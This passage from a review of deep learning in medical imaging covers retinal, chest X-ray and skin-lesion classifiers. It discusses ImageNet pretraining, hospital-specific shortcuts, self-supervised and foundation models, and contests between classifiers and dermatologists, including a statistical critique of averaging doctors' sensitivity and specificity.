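The comparison with doctors is harder to interpret. Eight ophthalmologists judged EyePACS-1 and seven judged Messidor-2, and the correct answer for each photograph was the majority vote of those same doctors. Each doctor's vote therefore counted towards the answer used to mark that doctor, which slightly raises the doctors' scores. The network also had an advantage because it learned from ophthalmologists' grades. If most ophthalmologists overlook a subtle sign, the photograph counts as healthy, and the network is marked correct for overlooking it too. Such signs may be common, because all eight doctors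 agreed on only 19.6% of the referable photographs in EyePACS-1. Screening for eye disease has no equivalent of a biopsy, which would have avoided this problem.

The AUCs of 0.99 also exclude 1,158 American photographs that the doctors considered not fully gradable. A clinic can't ignore these patients, and when Gulshan and colleagues counted an ungradable photograph as a reason for referral, specificity at the high-sensitivity threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%.

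They also measured how much labelling the method needs by training the network on larger and larger samples of the archive. Performance stopped improving at about 60,000 images. Extra opinions on each image helped for the images used to measure performance but not for the training images, so they recommended spending the graders' time on the former. The Stanford team had made a similar choice, training on images with labels of mixed quality and testing on biopsy-confirmed ones.

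### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to chest X-rays ten months after the skin study. The team, also at Stanford, described its network as "radiologist-level" in the title. The network was a 121-layer DenseNet, a design in which each layer receives the output of many earlier ones, and its training started from ImageNet weights.

The archive held 112,120 frontal X-rays of 30,805 patients, with labels for up to 14 diseases. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, without a doctor checking them against the images. Only about 1.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, so the team weighted the network's errors by how rare each class was, and a missed pneumonia counted roughly 80 times as much as a false alarm. They also flipped training images from left to right at random, which is harmless for a mole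 but puts the heart on the wrong side in a chest X-ray.

For the contest with doctors, four Stanford radiologists labelled 420 X-rays without any information about the patients. The team had no biopsies and took no majority vote. They treated each set of labels in turn as the truth and scored the others against it with the F1 score, which combines the positive predictive value (PPV) and the sensitivity:

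F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

A reader who finds half of the pneumonias and is right in 40% of the cases he flags has an F1 score of 0.44. The four radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, an average of 0.387. CheXNet scored 0.435, which was higher than the radiologists' average but lower than the best radiologist's score. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over the average ran from 0.005 to 0.084, which only just excludes zero.

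This score may not measure skill at finding pneumonia. CheXNet's F1 was its average agreement with four radiologists, while each radiologist's was the average agreement with three colleagues and CheXNet. All the scores are low because the radiologists disagreed so much about what pneumonia looks like. A network trained on thousands of reports by many radiologists may settle near the middle of their opinions, and so agree with each of them more often than they agree with one another, even if it is no better at recognizing the disease. Rajpurkar and colleagues list other limits. Neither CheXNet nor the radiologists saw the side-view X-ray, which up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require, or had the patient's history.

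### What the skin study influenced

Gulshan and colleagues developed their method independently of the skin study. They ran their tests in January and February 2016, a year before it appeared, and they mention an earlier public competition in which entrants used deep learning to grade retinal photographs. The two teams reached nearly the same design, probably because good pretrained networks had become freely available and anyone with a large medical archive could try one.

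CheXNet is a better place to look for the skin study's influence. It cites the skin study, along with the eye study and work on heart rhythms and brain bleeds, as evidence that algorithms had begun to surpass medical professionals. It does not cite the skin study for its method. That had a nearer source, since the researchers who released the X-ray archive had already tried ImageNet-pretrained networks on those images. The titles look more like borrowing. "Dermatologist-level" appeared in January 2017, "cardiologist-level" in July, and "radiologist-level" twice in the autumn. The first very likely suggested the others, though the resemblance doesn't prove it.

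Within dermatology, the evidence of the study's influence is more direct, because later researchers describe it themselves. Du‐Harpur and colleagues call the study a landmark. Ivanovic, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, write that it "galvanized the field". Brinker and colleagues took it as their starting point, and by 2019 they could cite several more publications reporting dermatologist-level networks.

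In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) write that fine-tuning from ImageNet has had "almost universal adoption" across medical specialties. Their examples include the skin study, along with work on chest X-rays, retinal photographs, early signs of Alzheimer's disease and the quality of embryos for IVF. The skin study was a famous example of a method that was spreading anyway, and it probably helped the method spread faster.

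### Does ImageNet pretraining help?

Almost everyone used ImageNet weights, but few had measured what difference the weights made. Raghu and colleagues trained each network twice, once from ImageNet weights and once from random ones, on about 250,000 retinal photographs and 223,000 chest X-rays. They tested two standard networks and a family of much smaller ones that they designed, with four or five plain layers. The table gives the AUC for referable eye disease.

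| Network | Weights (millions) | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.9 | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| Largest small network | 8.5 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Smallest small network | 1.1 | 0.958 | 0.958 |

On retinal photographs, pretraining on ImageNet raised the AUC by between 0 and 0.003. A network with one-twentieth of the weights came within 0.01 of Inception v3, although it was far worse at classifying everyday photographs. On chest X-rays, pretraining helped with some diseases and hurt with others. Gulshan and colleagues had reported that ImageNet weights improved their eye classifier, but the gain measured for the same architecture on similar photographs was 0.001.

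Pretraining on ImageNet helped ResNet-50 more when data were scarce. Raghu and colleagues trained the network on smaller samples of the retinal photographs. With 5,000 images, pretraining raised its AUC from 0.922 to 0.946, and with 10,000 from 0.933 to 0.948. The gain fell to 0.004 with 50,000 images and 0.001 with 100,000. For the smaller networks, pretraining made little difference even with 5,000 images. Raghu and colleagues concluded that pretraining mainly helps networks that are too large for the data.

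They also looked for the reason pretraining helps. Only the lowest two layers seemed to reuse what they had learned, so the usual explanation, that the general filters in the front layers carry over, was partly right. To test how much the filters mattered, the team drew random weights for each layer with the same average and spread as the pretrained ones, which removed every learned filter and kept only the scale of the numbers. Training still sped up a lot. With 10,000 images the AUC was 0.944, compared with 0.933 from an ordinary random start and 0.948 from the ImageNet weights. Most of the benefit in that experiment therefore came from starting with weights of a sensible size.

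The team didn't test skin images, so it is uncertain how far this applies to skin. Skin photographs are in colour and look more like ImageNet's pictures than X-rays do, and *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) reports that doubts about ImageNet mostly concern grey-scale medical images. The skin study also divided its large archive into hundreds of small classes, so it had little data for any one disease. These were good reasons to start from ImageNet weights, but the findings on the eye suggest that the archive and its labels contributed more to the result than the pretraining did.

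### A pneumonia network at other hospitals

The fourth step of the method, testing on held-back images, assumes that those images resemble the ones the network will be used on. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* by rebuilding CheXNet and trying it on X-rays from different hospitals. They had 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the same set used for CheXNet, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from Indiana University's network.

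A network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 on patients at Mount Sinai. One trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. Both did about as well on patients in Indiana as on new patients from the hospital where they were trained, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to reveal a modest drop. The NIH network was of little use for screening even at the NIH, because a threshold that caught 95% of the pneumonias also flagged three-quarters of the patients without pneumonia.

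A network trained on both archives did no better than the single-hospital networks when tested on each hospital's patients separately. Its AUC was 0.733 on new NIH patients and 0.805 on new Mount Sinai patients, although it was 0.931 on the two groups combined. On the Indiana patients, its AUC was 0.815.

The mix of patients explains this. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. About nine in ten pneumonias in the combined data therefore came from Mount Sinai, but only one in five of the other X-rays did. Labeling every Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia, without looking at the lungs, ranks most X-rays with pneumonia above most of the others. Zech and colleagues calculated that this rule alone has an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

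A network can use the rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray to mark left or right. Most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital, perhaps through differences in processing or compression. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward images from emergency department images every time. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the computer system stored one kind of image with black and white reversed.

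To show that the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
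| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on test images from the same hospitals and the worse it did on images from elsewhere. A cue like this, which is associated with the diagnosis in the training images but has nothing to do with the disease, is called a shortcut. The usual safeguards don't catch it. The researchers had kept each patient's images together, held back a test set and stopped training before the network overfitted, but the shortcut still improved the test results because the test images came from the same two hospitals.

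Some of the gap between hospitals came from the labels. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most of those patients were also inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The finding still matters to anyone who wants to combine archives, because archives from different sources will usually differ in these ways. The skin study pooled many sources too, so the same risk applied to it.

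### Learning from images without labels

A larger and more varied archive can make a network less dependent on a few hospitals, but labelling each image takes an expert's time. Hospitals also have many unlabelled images, and self-supervised learning uses them to train the network on a task whose answer is already in the images.

Azizi, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classifications*, tried this at Google on skin photographs and chest X-rays. They used self-supervised training on ImageNet photographs without their labels, then on unlabelled medical images, and finally fine-tuned the network on labelled medical images. The skin data came from an American teledermatology service and included 454,295 images for the unlabelled stage. For fine-tuning, they used 15,340 cases labelled by a panel of dermatologists and sorted into the 26 most common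 conditions and "other".

Their self-supervised task was contrastive learning, in a version called SimCLR. The program takes a batch of images and makes two altered copies of each by cropping, blurring and changing the colours. The network turns every copy into a list of 128 numbers, z. Training then pulls together the lists for two copies of the same image and pushes apart the lists for copies of different images. For a copy i whose partner is j, the loss to be made small is

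loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is a similarity between −1 and 1, the sum runs over every other copy k in the batch (including j), and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Suppose a batch has two images, so four copies, and τ is 0.1. If copy i has a similarity of 0.3 to its partner and 0.2 to each of the other two copies, the fraction in the brackets is 0.58 and the loss is 0.55. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0.1, the fraction is 0.999 and the loss is almost zero. To get there, the network has to describe what stays the same when the crop and colours change, which on a skin photograph is largely the lesion.

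The team also developed a variant for patients with several photographs. It pairs two different photographs of the same patient's condition, taken from different angles or in different light, instead of two altered copies of one photograph. This trains the network to ignore real differences between photographs as well as artificial ones.

On skin conditions, the same architecture after ordinary supervised ImageNet pretraining chose the right one of 27 classes 63.4% of the time. The best self-supervised version reached 70.0%. The gain came in stages:

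- Self-supervised training on ImageNet, instead of supervised, raised accuracy to 66.4%.
- Adding the unlabelled skin images raised it to 68.3%.
- Longer training with larger batches raised it to 69.4%.
- Pairing different photographs of the same patient raised it to 70.0%.

Almost half of the gain came before the network had seen any skin images. The lead was only 1.6 points over a stronger baseline, a larger network pretrained on 14 million labelled everyday photographs. On chest X-rays, the gain over ordinary pretraining was about 0.01 in AUC, and the lead over the stronger baseline was negligible.

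The saving in labels may matter more than the accuracy. Azizi and colleagues found that their self-supervised networks needed only 20% to 30% of the labelled skin cases to match the supervised baseline. They also tested the networks, with no further training, on a collection of mostly biopsy-labelled skin cancers and on the NIH chest X-rays. The self-supervised networks generally performed better than the baseline on both, and their advantage on the X-rays was larger than on images from the same source as their training data.

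### PanDerm, a foundation model for skin

Researchers next trained large networks, called foundation models, on as many unlabelled medical images as possible and adapted each one to many tasks. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) built one called PanDerm from 2,149,706 images, about 17 times as many as the skin study used.

| Type of image | Share of training images |
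|---|---|
| Crops of single lesions from whole-body photographs | 35.3% |
| Patches of microscope slides | 25.4% |
| Clinical images | 21.4% |
| Dermoscopic images | 17.9% |

These images come from far fewer patients than their total suggests. One study of 193 Australians supplied 405,856 of the whole-body crops, and 475 microscope slides supplied 377,764 of the patches, which together make up more than a third of the collection. Most of the clinical and dermoscopic images came from over 150 clinics in Australia and New Zealand, so they covered a wider range of cameras and doctors.

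PanDerm is not a convolutional network. It is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small square patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the description of every other. Its training has the following steps:

1. The program hides half of the patches in an image.
2. The main network, the encoder, turns each visible patch into a list of numbers.
3. A smaller network, the regressor, uses the visible patches to predict the lists for the hidden ones.
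4. A separate "teacher" network, whose weights do not change, processes the whole image and produces its own list for every patch.
5. The program adjusts the encoder and regressor so that their lists, for visible and hidden patches alike, move closer to the teacher's.

To predict a hidden patch, the encoder has to learn how the parts of a lesion relate to each other, for example what one edge of a mole is likely to look like given the opposite edge. Some earlier methods trained the network to reconstruct the missing pixels, but Yan and colleagues found that predicting the teacher's description worked better for subtle diagnostic features.

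The teacher was CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match pictures with their captions. The team also tried versions of CLIP that other groups had trained on biomedical or skin images, but OpenAI's general version was a better teacher, probably because the specialist versions were trained on far fewer pictures. PanDerm's encoder also began with ImageNet weights. Self-supervised training on skin images has therefore mostly supplemented pretraining on everyday photographs rather than replaced it. The last training run took a little over five days on four graphics processors.

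Yan and colleagues tested PanDerm on 28 benchmarks and in three studies with clinicians. In many of the benchmarks, they froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its output, which worked about as well as fine-tuning every layer. On ten public sets of pigmented lesions, they compared PanDerm with three other pretrained models. One was a transformer of the same size trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, which is the 2017 method with a newer network. PanDerm led by an average of 8.0% on clinical images, 5.1% on dermoscopic images and 0.9% on microscope slides, and it often needed only 10% to 30% of the labelled images to match the others. It also had the highest AUC for melanoma at seven outside centres.

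These gains are useful but moderate, and the tests have gaps. The benchmarks covered about 200 of more than 1,000 skin conditions, and results across skin tones and age groups were mainly given as overall accuracy, which can hide poor results on individual diseases. A test of whole-body screening also used patients from two Australian studies that had supplied images for pretraining. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* (2026) describes PanDerm as at the research stage, though hospitals can download it and fine-tune it on their own images.

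### A 2015 network against two language models in 2026

Large language models that accept images can also classify lesions, with no training on skin beyond what their developers happened to include. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), the dermatologist Magnus Lynch compared two of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with the older method. He started with an ImageNet-pretrained Inception v3, the network used in the skin study, and fine-tuned every layer on 68,011 clinical and dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive, which took about twenty minutes on one graphics processor. He then tested all three models on the same 200 lesions.

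The lesions came from MILK10k, a public dataset with a clinical and a dermoscopic image of each lesion. Biopsies had confirmed all 200 diagnoses, and half the lesions needed treatment or follow-up. Lynch removed these lesions, and every other image of the same lesion or patient, from the training data. The language models received both images and had to choose one of six diagnoses or answer "unsure", then give a second choice and say whether the patient could safely go home. The table shows how many lesions each program diagnosed correctly with its first choice.

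| Diagnosis (number of lesions) | Inception v3 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (30) | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Basal cell carcinoma (25) | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (25) | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| Actinic keratosis (20) | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Nevus (50) | 37 | 16 | 33 |
| Seborrheic keratosis (50) | 26 | 13 | 6 |
| All (200) | 125 | 84 | 85 |

Inception v3's lead of 40 lesions out of 200 is far too large to be due to chance. It also had the highest balanced accuracy over the six diagnoses, at 62%, compared with 47% for GPT-6 Astra and 44% for Claude Fable 5.1. With a second choice allowed, Inception v3 scored 173, GPT-6 Astra 134 and Claude Fable 5.1 138.

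Inception v3's lead over GPT-6 Astra is weaker evidence about melanoma. With only 30 melanomas, 13 correct answers can't be distinguished from 11, and 13 is a poor result in any case. Inception v3 called 14 of the 30 melanomas benign, 8 as nevi and 6 as seborrheic keratoses. GPT-6 Astra also got 14 wrong by calling them basal cell carcinoma, but a patient with that diagnosis would still be treated. Most of Inception v3's lead, 34 lesions out of 41, came from recognizing harmless lesions. Lynch set a separate threshold for the network's decisions about discharge, so the diagnoses alone don't show which program would have sent more patients with melanoma home.

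The test has other limits. One author ran it and published it on his own laboratory's website. It used 200 lesions, only 20 to 50 for each diagnosis. MILK10k was released through the same ISIC archive that supplied the training images, so Inception v3 had an advantage that it might lose in a clinic with different cameras and patients. Such an advantage can be large, as it was for the pneumonia networks.

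In Lynch's test, the language models received one prompt at default settings and no labelled examples. Each overused one diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra called 75 lesions basal cell carcinoma when 25 were, and Claude Fable 5.1 called 53 lesions actinic keratosis when 20 were. Inception v3, by contrast, had learned what these diagnoses look like in the ISIC archive from tens of thousands of labelled images. A few labelled examples in the prompt might have corrected some of the language models' bias.

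## Contests between classifiers and dermatologists after 2017

Most researchers who followed the Stanford study tested classifiers against doctors, which Lynch's test had not done. These contests grew from about 20 dermatologists to more than 600 physicians. Classifiers won most of the early contests, in which participants had to classify a dermoscopic image as melanoma or mole. Doctors did better when they knew more about the patient or had to choose from a longer list of diseases.

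### Melanoma or mole

In *Man against machine* (2018), Haenssle, Fink and colleagues trained Inception v4, a successor to the network used at Stanford, on dermoscopic images of melanomas and moles. The training set held more than 100,000 images, according to a press release about the study (Medical Xpress, *Man against machine*, 2018). The team then tested the network and 58 dermatologists from 17 countries on 100 of the most difficult lesions in the image library at Heidelberg's university hospital. Thirty of the dermatologists had used a dermatoscope for more than five years, and 17 for less than two.

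The doctors judged every lesion twice, first from the dermoscopic image alone and then, four weeks later, with a close-up photograph and the patient's age, sex and lesion site as well. The CNN had only the dermoscopic image both times.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, dermoscopic image only | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| Dermatologists, with photograph and patient details | 88.9% | 75.7% |
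| CNN, set to the doctors' first sensitivity | 86.6% | 82.5% |
| CNN, set to the doctors' first specificity | 95% | 71.3% |

The extra information raised the doctors' specificity by 4.4 points, which was statistically significant, and their sensitivity by 2.3 points, which was not, but the CNN still led. The choice of difficult lesions may have contributed to this. If dermatologists made that choice, they picked lesions that dermatologists tend to misdiagnose, which are not necessarily the ones a network misclassifies.

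A year later, Brinker, Hekler and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists*, ran a similar contest with 157 dermatologists from 12 German university hospitals. They trained their CNN on 12,378 open-source dermoscopic images and used 100 images for the contest. The doctors' average sensitivity was 74.1% and their average specificity 60.0%. The CNN's specificity was 86.5% at the doctors' average sensitivity, and its sensitivity was 87.5% at their average specificity. Chief physicians had the highest specificity of any rank, 69.2%, with a sensitivity of 73.3%. At that specificity, the CNN caught 84.5% of the melanomas.

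The doctors' sensitivities in this contest ranged from 40% to 100%, and their specificities from 21.3% to 91.3%. The test set contained 20 melanomas and 80 moles, so each melanoma accounted for five percentage points of a doctor's sensitivity. The doctor with the lowest specificity called about four in five moles malignant.

The same group held a parallel contest on 100 ordinary photographs, the type of image that made up most of the Stanford collection. Das, Cockerell and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer*, report that 145 dermatologists reached a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 64.4%. At that sensitivity the CNN's specificity was 68.2%, about level with the doctors, whereas it had led by a wide margin on dermoscopic images.

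Das and colleagues also describe contests with more diagnoses. Maron's team tested 112 German dermatologists on five classes of lesion. The doctors' specificity for malignancy was 59.8% at a sensitivity of 74.4%, while the CNN's specificity was 91.3% at a similar sensitivity. Fujisawa's team trained a CNN on only 4,867 photographs of 14 diseases. It correctly classified 92.4% of lesions as benign or malignant, compared with 85.3% for board-certified dermatologists and 74.4% for trainees. On lesions without pigment, a combined network correctly named the disease more often than the average of 95 readers, but not more often than readers with over ten years of experience. The doctors had their largest lead on photographs of 198 skin diseases, where senior clinicians averaged 83.29% accuracy and the best deep network reached 53.35%.

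### Seven diagnoses and 511 readers

In 2018 ISIC, which runs the public image archive, held a contest with seven categories of pigmented lesion. Three were cancers or their precursors: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a category combining actinic keratosis with Bowen's disease, the earliest form of squamous cell carcinoma. The other four were moles (nevi), seborrheic keratosis and similar growths, dermatofibromas (firm, harmless lumps), and lesions of the blood vessels.

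Philipp Tschandl of the Medical University of Vienna and his colleagues compared 139 algorithms from 77 laboratories with 511 readers from 63 countries, of whom 283 were board-certified dermatologists. The laboratories received 10,015 labelled images for training. The readers diagnosed random batches of 30 images from a test set of 1,511.

LISAvienna's *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of skin lesions is superior to humans* reports that the top three algorithms named 25.4 of 30 lesions correctly, while the 27 readers with more than ten years of experience named 18.8. The gap between all algorithms and all readers was much smaller, at 19.9 to 17.9. The wider gap compares the three best of 139 algorithms with the average of 27 experts. That is a reasonable comparison for a hospital, which would buy one of the best algorithms but employ ordinary experts. It doesn't show how the best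 algorithms compare with the best doctors.

The algorithms also had an advantage because most of the test images came from the same sources as the training set, which the Vienna team had built with the University of Queensland. Of the test images, 928 came from Vienna and 267 from a doctor in Queensland, according to the table of studies in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*. The other 316 came from Turkey, Sweden, New Zealand and Argentina. Experts trailed the algorithms by 11.4% on images from sources represented in the training set, but by 3.6%, about two-thirds less, on images from other sources.

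### Doctors with more to go on

Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, in *Man against machine reloaded* (2020), repeated the Heidelberg contest under what they called less artificial conditions. They used 100 pigmented and non-pigmented lesions covering ten diagnoses, of which 40 were malignant or premalignant. The classifier was Moleanalyzer Pro, a commercial CNN approved for sale in Europe that Haenssle had helped to develop. Its threshold was fixed in advance at 0.5. The 96 dermatologists said whether each lesion was malignant and what they would do about it.

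| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' diagnosis, dermoscopic image only | 83.8% | 77.6% |
| Doctors' diagnosis, with photograph and patient details | 90.6% | 82.4% |
| Doctors' decision, dermoscopic image only | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| Doctors' decision, with photograph and patient details | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| CNN | 95.0% | 76.7% |

The same doctors, assessing the same lesions, detected between 83.8% and 94.1% of the cancers, depending on how much information they had and whether they were asked about diagnosis or treatment. Doctors are more cautious when asked about treatment because they may remove a lesion even if they think it is probably benign. The doctors matched the CNN when they had the fuller information and were asked about treatment. The 40 most experienced doctors made the correct decision 88.5% of the time overall, compared with 84.0% for the CNN.

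The largest test of how much patient information helps diagnosis came from Seoul. Han, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of deep neural networks*, collected 10,426 biopsied lesions, including 1,222 cancers, from one hospital's records. The doctor who examined each patient had recorded a diagnosis before the biopsy. The team ran an existing classifier, developed with images from a different hospital, without changing it or the thresholds set in the earlier study. They also gave photographs of 1,320 of the cases to 44 other dermatologists, 30 cases each, with no information about the patients.

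| | Cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exact diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who examined the patients | 10,426 | 70.2% | 95.6% | 68.2% |
| Classifier | 10,426 | 62.7% | 90.0% | 49.2% |
| Dermatologists with photographs only | 1,320 | 65.8% | 85.7% | 37.7% |
| Classifier | 1,320 | 66.9% | 87.4% | 49.5% |

The exact diagnoses in the first two rows leave out 111 cases of diseases that were very rare or that the classifier had not been trained on. The classifier matched dermatologists who saw only photographs but did clearly worse than doctors who had seen the patient. A standard reader study would have included only the lower half of this table and reported that the classifier performed at the level of a dermatologist.

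On the 1,320 shared cases, the doctors who had examined the patients gave the exact diagnosis 68.1% of the time, 30 percentage points more often than the doctors working from photographs. The two groups had similar experience, averaging 7.1 and 5.7 years after certification, so most of the gap probably comes from the examination and the history. Some may come from the test format, since dermatologists don't usually pick from a list of 32 diseases.

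The study probably overestimates the examining doctors' sensitivity, though. Its records included only biopsied lesions, so they left out any cancer that a doctor mistook for something harmless and did not biopsy.

Han and colleagues also tested how much the list of possible diagnoses affects accuracy. Their classifier covered 178 diseases, but only 32 occurred in this part of the test. When they ignored its probabilities for the other 146, its top three diagnoses included the correct one more often than the examining doctors' three did. Its accuracy fell as they added the other diseases back. The 2017 test had similarly helped the Stanford network by counting only the branch of the disease tree that the images came from.

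### The 2026 test

By 2026 researchers had developed PanDerm, a foundation model that was stronger than the older networks and pretrained on more than two million skin images. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an older CNN and 652 physicians. The study appeared online in June and in the July issue of *JAMA Dermatology*. Yan had also led the development of PanDerm.

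The 1,117 cases came from an existing French test of dermoscopy skills and included rare and atypical tumours. Each case had a dermoscopic image, a clinical photograph and the patient's details. In each test, physicians sorted 100 cases, chosen at random within set groups, into nine categories. They completed 1,092 tests in total, and some took more than one.

| | Lesions named correctly |
|---|---|
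| Older CNN | 56.7% |
| Physicians with less than one year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with more than ten years of dermoscopy | 74.2% |

Every group of physicians beat the older CNN, reversing the results of the 2018 and 2019 contests. PanDerm, using dermoscopic images alone, did as well as physicians with three to ten years of experience. The experts outscored it by two lesions in 100. Their scores had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so roughly a third of them would have scored below PanDerm's average. It is therefore very unlikely that all the experts did better than the most advanced systems, as Luc Thomas, the senior author, claimed in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence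 in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*.

PanDerm did much better than the physicians on the simpler task of telling benign lesions from malignant ones. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, reports a balanced accuracy of 0.82 for PanDerm and 0.65 for the physicians, and a specificity of 94% for PanDerm and 65% for the physicians. PanDerm's AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the physicians' combined judgement.

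PanDerm leads here but trails in naming diseases partly because it was compared with different groups of physicians. The 0.65 is the score of all 652 physicians, including beginners. PanDerm also beat that full group at naming diseases, by 72.2% to 65.9%, and trailed only the experts.

The two scores also count different mistakes. If PanDerm classifies a basal cell carcinoma as a squamous cell carcinoma, the answer is wrong in the nine-category test but correct in the benign-or-malignant test, because both are cancers. PanDerm can therefore choose the wrong disease fairly often and still correctly classify most lesions as benign or malignant.

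Caution also lowered the physicians' scores. If a doctor thinks that a spot has a 30% chance of being melanoma and a 70% chance of being a mole, "mole" is the best diagnosis, but most doctors would still treat the spot as suspicious. Each harmless lesion that they treat this way lowers their specificity. The physicians' scores suggest that they did this often. They named 65.9% of lesions correctly, so classing each lesion by its name would have put at least that share correctly into benign or malignant. Only about 65% were classed correctly, which the names could explain only if nearly every misnamed lesion was also put in the wrong class. The physicians therefore probably made the benign-or-malignant choice as a separate and more cautious judgement.

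PanDerm's balanced accuracy of 0.82 and specificity of 94% imply a sensitivity of about 70%, and the same calculation gives about 65% for the physicians. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) describes physicians in general as more sensitive than the AI, but these averages don't support that, although the most experienced physicians did have the highest sensitivity. Lowering PanDerm's threshold for calling a lesion malignant would have caught more cancers but misclassified more benign lesions, and the AUC of 0.91 suggests that this would have been a good trade.

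Haenssle's dermatologists had improved when given more information, but PanDerm got worse. Anriot and colleagues, quoted in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026), think this is probably because the model was trained on close-up photographs, while the test photographs showed the lesion from further away. They also noticed that many of the cancers it missed were on the hands and feet, which may be rare in public training images.

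The test had its own biases. Thomas's group had written it years earlier to examine students in dermoscopy, and most of the physicians were French, so some had probably trained in the tradition it was based on. Most patients were of European origin. The experts' two-point lead over PanDerm and PanDerm's lead over beginners might both disappear on a test written elsewhere.

### Why the average doctor falls below the curve

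Most of these contests summarize the doctors' performance by their average sensitivity and specificity, which makes the group look less skilled than its members are. For example, a cautious dermatologist might have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, while one who orders fewer biopsies might have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. Their average is 77.5% on both measures.

To see whether the two are equally skilled, assume that each lesion gives a reader some level of suspicion, which can be written as a number. For benign lesions the numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For cancers they follow the same distribution shifted upwards by d, so a larger d means a more skilled reader. The reader calls a lesion malignant if the number is above a personal threshold c. Statisticians call this the equal-variance normal model, and it gives

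sensitivity = Φ(d − c)  and  specificity = Φ(c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For reader A, Φ(c) = 0.60 gives c = 0.25, and Φ(d − c) = 0.95 gives d − c = 1.64, so d is about 1.9. For reader B the two numbers swap places, and d is again about 1.9. They have the same skill and lie on the same curve. With a threshold halfway between theirs, at c = 0.95, a reader of that skill would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 83%.

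If two dermatologists, A and B, are equally skilled but work at different points on the same ROC curve, a classifier with the same skill can appear to beat them. In this example, their average sensitivity and average specificity are both 77.5%. If a researcher set the classifier to 77.5% specificity, its sensitivity would be 87%, almost ten points above their average. This happens because the curve bows outwards, so the midpoint of a straight line between two of its points falls inside it. Haenssle's team made this kind of comparison in 2018, and Brinker's did in 2019.

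*Human Versus Machine* (2021), a review of how researchers make these comparisons, concludes that using people's average sensitivity and specificity always puts them at a disadvantage. It lists the Stanford skin study, the 2018 Heidelberg contest and Gulshan's eye study among the prominent papers that compare people with a classifier's ROC curve.

The size of the error from averaging depends on how much the doctors differ in caution. In the 2018 contest, the doctors' standard deviation was 9.3 points for sensitivity and 11.2 for specificity. If all of that spread came from differences in caution, not skill, then under the normal model the doctors' true curve would have a specificity of 74% to 77% at their average sensitivity, compared with the 71.3% they averaged. The CNN's specificity was 82.5%, so its lead would shrink from 11 points to between 6 and 8.

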